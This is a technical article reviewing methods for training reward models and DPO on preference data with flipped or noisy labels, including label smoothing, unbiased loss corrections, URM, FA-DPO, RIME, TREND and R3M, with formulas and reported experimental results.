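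1. Remove a fixed share of the examples, those with the largest losses.
2. Apply C-Mixup to the rest.
3. Update the model on the blends, and use it to select examples again in the next round.

The method also periodically tries several bandwidths and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. Mixing improved the detection of noisy examples by up to 5%, and cleaning improved the results of mixing. However, the method starts with small-loss selection, which tends to keep errors that follow a simple pattern, and this test used only noise that was independent of the content.

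Neither C-Mixup nor RC-Mixup was designed for reward models. Unlike measurements, response ratings can depend on the annotator. One annotator's 3 may be another's 4, so two responses with the same rating may not be equally good. A developer could adjust for each annotator's average rating before choosing which responses to mix.

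## Correcting the reward loss for flipped labels

A developer who knows how often annotators record the wrong preference can build that rate into the loss without changing the preference pairs. The standard corrections all assume that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, but they change a reward model's scores in very different ways, and one of them makes the scores less accurate.

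The ordinary loss on a pair with margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). If the recorded label is flipped, the correct loss is ℓ(−m). The two losses differ by exactly the margin, since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, which makes the corrections easy to compare.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains on a soft label that gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

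This loss has a slope of ε − σ(−m), so it is lowest where the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2, the minimum is at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The loss rises at larger margins, so training never pushes a margin towards infinity. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the DPO version to a 2023 note by Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. They add that Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained reward models with the same loss in *Secrets of RLHF*.

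Label smoothing limits overconfidence but does not correct for flipped labels. Flipping 20% of labels at random turns a 90% preference into a recorded 74%. Smoothing then lowers the best prediction to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%, which gives a reward margin of 0.59 instead of the 2.20 that corresponds to 90%. Smoothing has the same effect here as randomly flipping a fifth of the labels again. The better response still ranks first because the prediction stays above 50%.

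### The unbiased correction

A different approach is to look for a loss g that, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Let m be the margin in favour of the response that the annotator really prefers. The dataset records this preference correctly with probability 1 − ε, so g has to satisfy

(1 − ε)g(m) + εg(−m) = ℓ(m).

The same must hold when the annotator prefers the other response, which reverses the signs:

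(1 − ε)g(−m) + εg(m) = ℓ(−m).

Multiply the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtract. The terms in g(−m) cancel, and because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε,

g(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues introduced this correction for ordinary classification in 2013. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to reward models and to DPO, calling the DPO version robust DPO.

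At ε = 0.2, the weights on the two terms are 4/3 and −1/3, and the loss simplifies to ℓ(m) − m/3. The correction therefore subtracts a multiple of the margin from the ordinary loss, while smoothing adds one. As m grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero but −m/3 keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound on a pair that the model fits. If the same pair had a hundred judgements, the flipped ones would limit the margin. With a single judgement per pair, a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by memorising labels, including the wrong ones. This can happen because the correction is right only on average over possible flips, and the network trains on just one set of them.

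### Robust DPO on film reviews and dialogue

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations for the opening of each IMDb film review, and a sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model, giving more positive reviews higher rewards. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with a probability of 40%, and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the average reward of the final model's reviews.

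| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | Smoothing, 40% flipped | Unbiased correction, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction matched clean training in DPO and nearly matched it with a reward model. Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model, so the two sets of results are less similar than Ray Chowdhury and colleagues say. The corrected loss has no lower bound, but this caused no visible trouble, perhaps because training lasted only 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data.

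They also trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, whose true flip rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The comparison is somewhat unfair to conservative DPO, which used the value of ε that suited robust DPO.

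*Provably Robust DPO* also contains a guarantee. If training changes only the last layer of the language model, the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of trainable weights and n the number of pairs. Reaching a given quality therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. By that measure, the 10,000 film review pairs were worth about 400 clean ones, so the task was probably an easy one. The guarantee assumes random flips at a known rate and sampled responses that are varied enough. For a full neural network, the bound includes an error that more data does not remove.

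### How much random noise the ordinary losses tolerate

The value of a correction depends on how badly training does without one. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed DPO and two related methods, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They studied models after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, rather than assuming that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

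In their simplified setting, prompts fall into two groups, and the response that is right for one group is wrong for the other. The embeddings of each group cluster around their own direction, and a number γ measures how tight the clusters are. With N training examples and d dimensions, the model ranks at most a share

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

of new pairs wrongly, with high probability, provided that the clusters are far enough apart and the flip rate stays below one half by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N). Here c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on the error, so tight clusters and enough data make ordinary training tolerate random flips almost up to 50%. Flips shrink the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups without changing its direction, as they do for the average difference vector of a linear reward model.

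With looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. It depends on ε in the same way as the guarantee for robust DPO, even though these losses contain no correction. A correction may therefore save little data when only the ranking matters, and its clearest benefit is to restore the size of the margins.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express particular attitudes, with up to half of the labels flipped. The distance between the average embeddings was 18.3 for statements about a willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the acausal trade statements. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the statements better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter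 model did worse on both. These data are much simpler than pairs of long answers, whose embeddings may be much closer together.

Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when each example has its own flip rate. They argue that the proof only needs to limit how many labels are wrong. Limiting the number of errors cannot be enough if the errors favour one feature, because such errors also change the direction of the average.

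### A loss that limits the influence of contradicted labels

Instead of correcting the average loss, a developer can train the model to predict the recorded label, flips included. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose the loss

−log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε).

This loss is called the unbiased reward model loss (URM), and its DPO version is called UDPO. The fraction equals σ(m) + aσ(−m). Multiplying it by 1 − ε, which only adds a constant to the loss, gives (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), the probability of the recorded label under random flips. URM therefore makes the same correction as the noise matrix placed after the output in the BERT experiments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with ε = 0.05.

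With the right ε, this loss is lowest at the true preference probability. In the example with a 90% preference and 20% flips, it recovers the margin of 2.20, as the unbiased correction does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected it as biased because its average value differs from that of the ordinary loss on clean labels, but training depends on where a loss is lowest.

The two corrections reach that margin in different ways. The table shows the gradient weight of a clear pair at ε = 0.2 when the model already ranks the responses correctly by a margin of 5. A negative weight means the gradient step moves the margin against the recorded label.

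| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Label smoothing | −0.193 | 0.793 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.340 | 1.327 |
| URM | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Balancing one flipped label takes about 148 correct labels with the ordinary loss. With the unbiased correction or URM, it takes only about four, which is how many correct labels the data contains for each flipped one. But the unbiased correction makes the flipped label's step larger, so the correct labels have to cancel a larger step, whereas URM makes the steps for both flipped and correct labels small. A small batch with more flips than expected therefore disturbs URM much less. URM's loss is also bounded, so a label that the model firmly contradicts adds at most log(1/a) = 1.39 to the loss.

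URM, like small-loss selection, can preserve a mistake that the reward model learned early, such as a preference for long answers, because correct labels that contradict the mistake lose influence.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared reward models on Anthropic's helpful dialogues (HH) and on TL;DR, with the original labels and with 20% or 40% of them flipped. A fine-tuned language model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's default response. The table gives percentage win rates with the original labels, then with 40% flipped.

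| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, HH | Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | Qwen3-1.7B, HH | Qwen3-1.7B, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.0 / 69.7 | 79.4 / 69.1 | 63.4 / 43.9 | 81.3 / 63.3 |
| Label smoothing | 80.7 / 70.1 | 80.8 / 69.9 | 64.2 / 46.2 | 80.4 / 66.4 |
| Unbiased correction | 79.9 / 72.4 | 77.3 / 68.6 | 65.7 / 52.1 | 76.8 / 64.7 |
| URM | 81.4 / 72.6 | 82.8 / 77.5 | 67.6 / 58.2 | 81.5 / 71.6 |

URM came first in every column, though some leads are under a point and the results have no margins of error. Smoothing and the unbiased correction did little for Llama's reward models on average. But in DPO, the unbiased correction raised Llama's win rate, averaged over both datasets and all three flip rates, from 71.4% to 84.7%, close to UDPO's 85.9%, while smoothing lowered it to 70.7%. The ranking of the corrections therefore depends on the training method as well as the noise.

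URM's smaller steps might have acted like a lower learning rate, so Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested a version rescaled to keep the maximum step the same as in ordinary training. It did about equally well. On UltraFeedback, a more varied dataset, URM raised the win rate from 68.9% to 72.5% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.3% to 64.6% with Qwen3-8B.

### When the flip rate is wrong or varies

If a share q of judgements favours a response, and the developer corrects for a flip rate of ε̂, both the unbiased correction and URM aim for a preference probability of

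(q − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂).

The next table shows this formula and the smoothing formula applied to several kinds of pairs. The developer assumes a flip rate of 20% in every case.

| True preference | Labels flipped | Recorded preference | With smoothing | With unbiased correction or URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20%, at random | 74% | 64% | 90% |
| 90% | None | 90% | 74% | Above 100% |
| 90% | 40%, at random | 58% | 55% | 63% |
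| 60% | None | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 60% for the shorter response | 40% of those for the shorter response | 36% | 42% | 27% |

No finite margin can produce a target above 100%. With such a target, the unbiased loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even with unlimited data, while URM levels off but still favors a larger margin. This can happen when flip rates vary between pairs. For example, if half the pairs in a dataset have no flips and the other half have a 40% flip rate, the average is 20%. Correcting every pair for that average gives the clean pairs unlimited margins and the noisy pairs margins of 0.55, when both should have margins of 2.20.

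In the last row, annotators favour long answers, and the recorded preference is on the wrong side of 50%. Correcting for random flips strengthens this bias because the formula moves every preference further from 50%. Smoothing weakens the bias slightly but does not restore the correct order of the two answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues claim that overestimating the flip rate is safe. They prove that URM still finds the best solution if the true rate is lower than the assumed one. The result also holds when the rate varies between pairs, provided that the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest true rate. The proof assumes that the true preference probability of every pair is 1, so the correct margin is infinite and a correction cannot overshoot it.

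The correction can make a reward model overconfident about close calls, which real datasets contain. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response and no label is flipped, but the developer assumes a 40% flip rate. The corrected target is then (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 100%, so the reward model would learn to be certain about a pair that divides people. The experiments with reward models could easily miss this overconfidence because picking the best of 20 responses depends only on which score is highest. Training a language model by reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores.

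### A flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues replace the single flip rate with an estimate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

−log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the language model in training gives to the recorded preference and ε(x) is the flip probability of pair x. With the same ε for all pairs, this is UDPO up to a constant. A logistic regression computes ε(x) from three kinds of features: the lengths of the two responses, their log probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards, which are the log ratios in the DPO loss. For each kind it uses the average of the two values and the absolute difference between them.

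Training goes through the data once:

1. Train the language model briefly with ordinary DPO, as a warm-up.
2. Hold the language model fixed and update the flip model on several small batches. The flip probability rises for kinds of pairs whose labels the language model tends to contradict.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and update the language model on several small batches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on new data.

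Unlike the uniform corrections, FA-DPO can reverse a label, because its gradient weight is zero when the flip probability ε(x) is 0.5 and negative above that. For example, if the flip model gives a pair a flip probability of 0.9 and the language model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.2, the weight is −0.17, so the language model learns the opposite preference.

Xu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues with a much larger gap between preferred and rejected responses. To create structured noise, they set up another logistic model on the same kinds of features and flipped every label to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8. They adjusted this model until it flipped the desired share of pairs. They limited FA-DPO's own flip model to the length features so that it would not exactly match the source of the noise.

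The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that each model ranked correctly after training with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped.

| Model and dataset | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 58.6 / 51.9 | 59.0 / 53.9 | 61.7 / 47.7 | 69.8 / 70.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 83.5 / 58.6 | 82.5 / 60.9 | 87.8 / 56.8 | 98.1 / 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 73.9 / 65.0 | 75.2 / 65.7 | 74.0 / 64.0 | 78.8 / 78.9 |
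| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 71.4 / 62.1 | 73.0 / 63.2 | 72.0 / 63.1 | 78.1 / 78.5 |

FA-DPO did no worse with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, which is less surprising given how the labels were flipped. Every label above the threshold was flipped, and the rest were unchanged. Labels that are always wrong are as informative as labels that are always right if the model can identify which ones are wrong. A uniform correction cannot use that information because it assumes a flip rate below one half for every pair. A model could recover much less from the labels of annotators who make mistakes on 40% of difficult pairs.

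The language model needs the warm-up to learn what a good response looks like from the correct majority of labels before it can detect that the labels of, say, very long pairs are flipped. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with a warm-up and 77–85% without one.

The quality of the generated responses improved less consistently. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate over the starting model was 68.5% for FA-DPO and 56.1% for DPO. With Pythia-1B and UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of the test pairs correctly and DPO 68.2%, but their win rates were nearly equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%. The comparison on original labels is the better guide to what a developer would gain, because it includes only the errors already in the dataset.

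### Telling a flip from a close call

If annotators choose a response 55% of the time, the true preference may be 55% with no flipped labels, or 95% with a flip rate of 44%, since 0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.05 ≈ 0.55. More judgements of the same kind would not show which is true, and most pairs have only one judgement. FA-DPO can tell the two apart only through its features and what the language model has learned from other pairs.

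Xu and colleagues prove their results under assumptions that remove much of this problem. They prove that the language model reaches the right solution if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the language model already predicts the true preferences. Neither proof covers the actual procedure, in which both models start out wrong and learn from each other. The proof for the flip model also requires every true preference to differ from 50% by some minimum amount. The information that a pair gives about flips is roughly proportional to (1 − 2p)², where p is the true preference probability. That factor is 0.81 for a preference of 95% and 0.01 for one of 55%. It is zero at 50%, because flipping labels then doesn't change how often each response is preferred.

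The experiments also avoid the problem, because Xu and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less before flipping any labels. This cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. The test set contained no such pairs either, even in the runs that trained on the full dataset. Xu and colleagues describe a flip probability of 0.5 as a sign that a pair is ambiguous, and they consider it an advantage that FA-DPO then gives the pair no weight. But ignoring the labels of a close call can make the language model overconfident about it.

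FA-DPO learns its flip probabilities from the noisy labels alone. Having several careful judges re-examine a sample of pairs would provide better evidence, because they would correct accidental errors but still disagree with one another on close calls. A developer could then fit the flip model to that sample, using features such as which response is longer to detect errors that favour one kind of response.

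## A preference filter tested on errors that follow features

A developer can filter out labels that look wrong and train on the rest, instead of correcting the loss for an assumed flip rate. Some of the most controlled tests of such filters come from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which simulated robots learn from comparisons of short segments of their behaviour. Training alternates between the reward model and the agent that controls the robot, and a teacher keeps comparing segments of the agent's latest behaviour.

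The teacher is usually a script that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. The agent never receives the true reward. Researchers therefore know the correct label of every pair, can flip as many labels as they like, and can score the finished agent by the true reward. The drawback is that the script labels every pair with full certainty, even when the two totals almost match.

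### How RIME sorts labels

In this setting, Heo and colleagues' MCP blends preference pairs, whereas Cheng and colleagues' RIME sorts them. For each pair, RIME computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded label and the reward model's prediction, which measures how far the two probability distributions differ. When the label gives one choice a probability of 100%, the divergence equals the ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the probability the reward model gives that choice. RIME is therefore a form of small-loss selection. It adds two thresholds and a warm start to PEBBLE, the standard method, which has no defence against noisy labels.

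1. Before asking for labels, let the agent explore, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Train the reward model to predict this exploration reward (the warm start).
2. Collect new labels, and compute the divergence for every label so far.
3. Trust the labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold.
4. Reverse the labels whose divergence is above 6.9, which means that the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.1%.
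5. Train the reward model on the trusted and reversed labels, leave out the rest, train the agent, and return to step 2.

The lower threshold is

−log ρ + ρ/2 + βs.

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The term βs makes the filter more tolerant early on, when the agent keeps reaching unfamiliar states.

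The rest of the threshold follows from assuming that the reward model's loss on the correct label is at most ρ for every pair. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and each flipped label at most 1 − e^(−ρ). The loss on a flipped label is therefore at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is about −log ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and flipped labels have losses of at least 2.35.

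This makes the strong assumption that the reward model already ranks every pair correctly, including those with flipped labels, because the two ranges are separate only if ρ is below 0.69. Pairs that people find hard to rank would also break the assumption. In practice, RIME takes ρ from labels that its own filter accepted.

Cheng and colleagues warn that selection errors accumulate, since a poor reward model picks poor labels and then trains on them. The warm start addresses part of this problem. The exploration reward measures novelty rather than progress on the task, but it gives the filter a better starting point than random weights. The warm start also lets the agent keep the value estimates it learned while exploring, which PEBBLE discards.

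### RIME and TREND under random flips

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three tasks in which a simulated body walks or runs and three in which a robot arm handles objects. The next table gives results on four of these tasks with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The Walker and Quadruped scores are total rewards out of 1,000, and the other two are success rates in per cent.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
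|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| PEBBLE, dropping the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

Label smoothing barely helped. Dropping a growing share of the pairs, up to 30%, came close to RIME on Quadruped and Button Press, but this method had an advantage because the 30% limit matched the true error rate. Averaged over five error rates, RIME beat PEBBLE on every task except Cheetah, a running task, where they tied at about 600.

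Removing RIME's warm start lowered its score on Walker, with 1,000 labels, from 741 to 457. On Button Press, with 20,000 labels, removing the lower threshold hurt most, cutting the success rate from 80% to 35%. RIME needed more labels as errors became more common. At a 30% flip rate, halving the labels on Button Press lowered its success rate to 39%.

In one test, five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices differed from those of an expert-written reward function, though some of these differences may be reasonable disagreement about what a good backflip looks like. RIME learned consecutive backflips from these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

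*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extended co-teaching to three reward models. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of pairs with the smallest losses and passes them to the next model in a circle to train on. On Hammer with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the selected labels were correct, so out of 100 pairs the selection kept about 48 of the 60 correct labels and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Training each model on its own selection worked less well, but still better than PEBBLE.

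TREND also gives the agent one to three expert demonstrations of the task, and much of its success depends on them. On Button Press with 40% of the preference labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model filter alone succeeded about 40% of the time, and the filter with one demonstration succeeded about 90% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the script with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a model that compared pictures of the two segments. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of Gemini's labels were wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 20% without the filter or demonstrations. These errors were presumably not random, so a filter can work despite some structured noise when it has clean demonstrations. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

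### Four kinds of structured error

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the segments contain.

Trajectory feature noise affects pairs whose segments differ greatly in one feature, such as joint torque. If Δ is the average torque of the first segment minus that of the second, the paper's formula gives a flip probability of (1 + |Δ|)/(2 + |Δ|) when Δ is positive and 1/(2 + |Δ|) when it is negative. These two values add up to one, so if the segments are in random order, the formula flips half of all labels on average. The error rates in the experiments were set between 10% and 40%, so the paper must have used a variant of this formula.

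Trajectory similarity noise is more likely to flip a pair's label when its two segments look alike. One version sets the flip probability to 1 divided by the squared distance between the segments, capped at 1. Another measures the distance between compressed codes from a variational autoencoder.

Margin-dependent noise flips the labels of the pairs that the current reward model is least certain about, so the affected pairs change as the model learns. A pair with a margin near zero has a loss of about 0.69 whether its label is right or wrong, so no threshold on the loss can separate the wrong labels from the right ones.

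Language-model noise consists of the real mistakes a vision-language model makes when it acts as the teacher. Li and colleagues also combined margin-dependent noise with each of the scripted kinds.

The table shows average returns over five runs with 30% of labels wrong, for RIME and then for PEBBLE.

| Errors | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
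| Trajectory feature | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| Similar segments | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| Similar codes | 663 / 196 | 369 / 490 | 230 / 185 |
| Margin-dependent | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
| Feature and margin | 338 / 216 | 403 / 356 | 130 / 149 |
| Similar segments and margin | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |
| Similar codes and margin | 267 / 428 | 433 / 440 | 150 / 102 |

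Li and colleagues conclude that methods without denoising can outperform RIME in most settings, but this conclusion depends on comparing RIME with the best of three other methods in each setting. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher average in 54 of the 84 comparisons with structured errors on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, and in 39 of 48 on the robot-arm tasks. Even against the best of three, RIME was behind in 81% of settings on Cheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped, based on the returns reported in the paper. These figures are lower than the 94%, 63% and 56% given in its text.

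Cheetah is the exception. RIME and PEBBLE were about equal there under random flips, but PEBBLE did better in 18 of the 28 comparisons with structured errors. With 40% of labels wrong on similar segments with small margins, RIME's return was 0.04 and PEBBLE's was 280.

The results don't clearly show that structured errors are harder for RIME than random ones. At an error rate of 10%, structured errors lowered its return more than random flips did in 20 of 24 comparisons, but at 20% they did so in only 11. For the hybrid of feature and margin noise, Li and colleagues tried several weightings for each task and rate and kept one, apparently the most harmful, which biases the comparison toward finding structured errors harder. The random-flip baseline is also uncertain. With 30% random flips on Walker, Li and colleagues measured a return of 363 for RIME, while Cheng and colleagues had reported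 741 with the same number of labels. Against a baseline of 741, all seven structured errors in the Walker column would count as harder than random flips, instead of only two.

Some structured errors did less harm than random flips. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 46% of the labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B were wrong. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under random flips at the same rate (values closer to zero are better). Most of the wrong labels were for comparisons between nearly identical images, so they did little to distort the reward model. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal, 30% to 46% of the labels from the Qwen models were wrong, and no agent learned the task.

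### How a filter confirms errors it has learned

A filter based on the reward model's predictions works only while those predictions are more accurate than the labels. Suppose a teacher's errors have trained the reward model to score violent movements too highly, so that it scores the worse of two segments higher by a margin of 3. A wrong label on this pair matches the model's prediction, so its loss is only 0.05 and the filter keeps it. A correct label has a loss of 3.05, and a lower threshold of 2.5 would exclude it. If the margin grows to 7, the loss on the correct label exceeds the upper threshold of 6.9, so RIME reverses the label, making it wrong. The next update widens the margin, and the filter then removes more of the correct labels.

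Random flips rarely start this cycle because they share no pattern that a model could learn. TREND's exchange between models may not stop the cycle, because three models trained on the same biased labels would probably learn the same bias.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing this mechanism directly. They flipped the labels where the wrong answer was closest to the reward model's own predictions, so that the filter would tend to accept the errors. RIME did worse with these flips than with random ones in 19 of 24 comparisons, including all of those on Cheetah and the three robot-arm tasks. But it did better on Walker at all four error rates, possibly because when a reward model is mostly right, the wrong answers closest to its predictions are errors on close calls, which do little harm.

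None of these errors is quite like annotators' preference for long answers. Li and colleagues define the flip probability as the same whichever segment comes first, and most of their errors fall on pairs that are hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues ran the closest test, in which the teacher gives more weight to the end of each segment. With this teacher instead of a perfect one, RIME's score on Walker fell from 959 to 952, and PEBBLE's fell from 877 to 763. But PEBBLE lost almost nothing on the other three tasks, so this bias may have changed few labels.

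Information from outside the reward model can break the cycle. When Li and colleagues supplied RIME with the share of wrong labels and the fact that the errors fell on similar segments, it left out that share of the pairs, starting with the most similar, and consistently did better on Walker. When the share was not supplied, keeping only the least similar half of the pairs still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. To use either method, a developer would first have to find out what kind of mistake the annotators make.

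*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) learns a single representation of all the preferred segments, without a filter, and rewards behaviour that resembles it. This reduces the influence of scattered errors, though the method still degraded at a 40% error rate. A bias shared by the preferred segments would become part of the representation.

### Rewards that are accurate only on familiar states

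A reward model can rank nearly all test pairs correctly and still produce a bad agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in a task where a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. With 52,326 correctly labelled pairs, the reward model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the agent trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for an agent trained on the true reward. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned that moving further in that direction is always better, and the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

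Label noise made such failures worse. Tien and colleagues simulated users who chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, made random mistakes on 10% of pairs, paid less attention to early behaviour, or skipped pairs of poor segments. Test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance dropped sharply.

They also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences which cannot change the best policy. The table compares correct labels with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model on the feeding task. A lower distance is better.

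| States used for the comparison | Correct labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| States in the reward model's training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| States reached while training the agent | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looks closer to the truth on the training data but is further from it on the states that matter for the agent. The gaps are small and come from three runs on one task, so they suggest a reversal but don't establish it. The labels also contained little noise. In the cases where Tien and colleagues counted this simulated user's errors, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong.

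Irrelevant inputs may explain part of the effect. When the reward model received features that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles, noisy labels raised the measured gap between the training states and the agent's states from 4.7 to 13.2. Without those features, the gap rose only from 7.0 to 8.0.

More data helped on the feeding task when the labels were correct, raising the success rate from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Larger noisy datasets, however, seemed to make the agents worse. By contrast, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend with noisy labels as with noiseless ones, though slightly less clean. It drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

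A test set drawn from the same behaviour as the training data cannot reveal this kind of failure, even if all its labels are correct. Tien and colleagues collected every label before training the agent, whereas PEBBLE, RIME and TREND keep collecting labels from the teacher on new behaviour during training. These later labels can correct the reward model's errors on the states the agent reaches, unless the filter discards the labels that contradict the reward model.

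## Reward models that estimate which preference labels to trust

RIME uses two thresholds to decide whether to trust, reverse or ignore a label. Other methods learn during training how much to trust each label. FA-DPO, for example, learns the probability that each pair's label was flipped. R3M, RE-PO and SelectiveRM learn from the noisy labels alone, while CleanRM also uses a small set of clean labels.

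### R3M: an error term for every pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an error term δ to the margin m of each preference pair. It stands for anything other than quality that pushed the annotator towards the recorded choice. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

The penalty λ|δ| keeps δ at exactly zero for most pairs, in line with the assumption that few labels are wrong. Training repeats three steps:

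1. Compute the pair's margin m under the current reward model.
2. Set δ to max(τ − m, 0), where τ = log(1/λ − 1).
3. Hold δ fixed and update the reward model on the loss above.

With λ = 0.2, τ is 1.39. A pair with a margin of 3 has no error term, while a pair with a margin of −5 gets an error term of 6.39, which raises its total to 1.39. The gradient weight at 1.39 is 0.2, so R3M in effect caps every pair's gradient weight at λ. With this cap, it takes about 30 correct labels instead of 148 to balance one flipped label on a clear pair with a margin of 5.

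The cap also changes what the reward model learns from closely split preferences. If 60% of people prefer a response and no label is wrong, a reward model trained with λ = 0.2 and plenty of data predicts 87%, because the minority's labels have less influence than they should. If random flips reduce a 90% preference to 74% in the labels, the model predicts 93%, which is close to correct. In the earlier example, where annotators favour long answers and 36% of labels prefer the better, shorter one, R3M lowers that figure to 11%.

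Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and responses. The squared error of the learned rewards is at most proportional to

(4s + C₀K) / n,

where n is the number of pairs, s the number of corrupted labels, K the number of prompt–response combinations and C₀ a constant. More data removes the error only if wrong labels become an ever smaller share of the total. If 20% of labels are always wrong, s/n stays at 0.2. The theorem also sets the penalty to a value that corresponds to λ = 1 in the loss above. At that value every error term is zero, so the theorem as written describes ordinary training and doesn't show an advantage for R3M.

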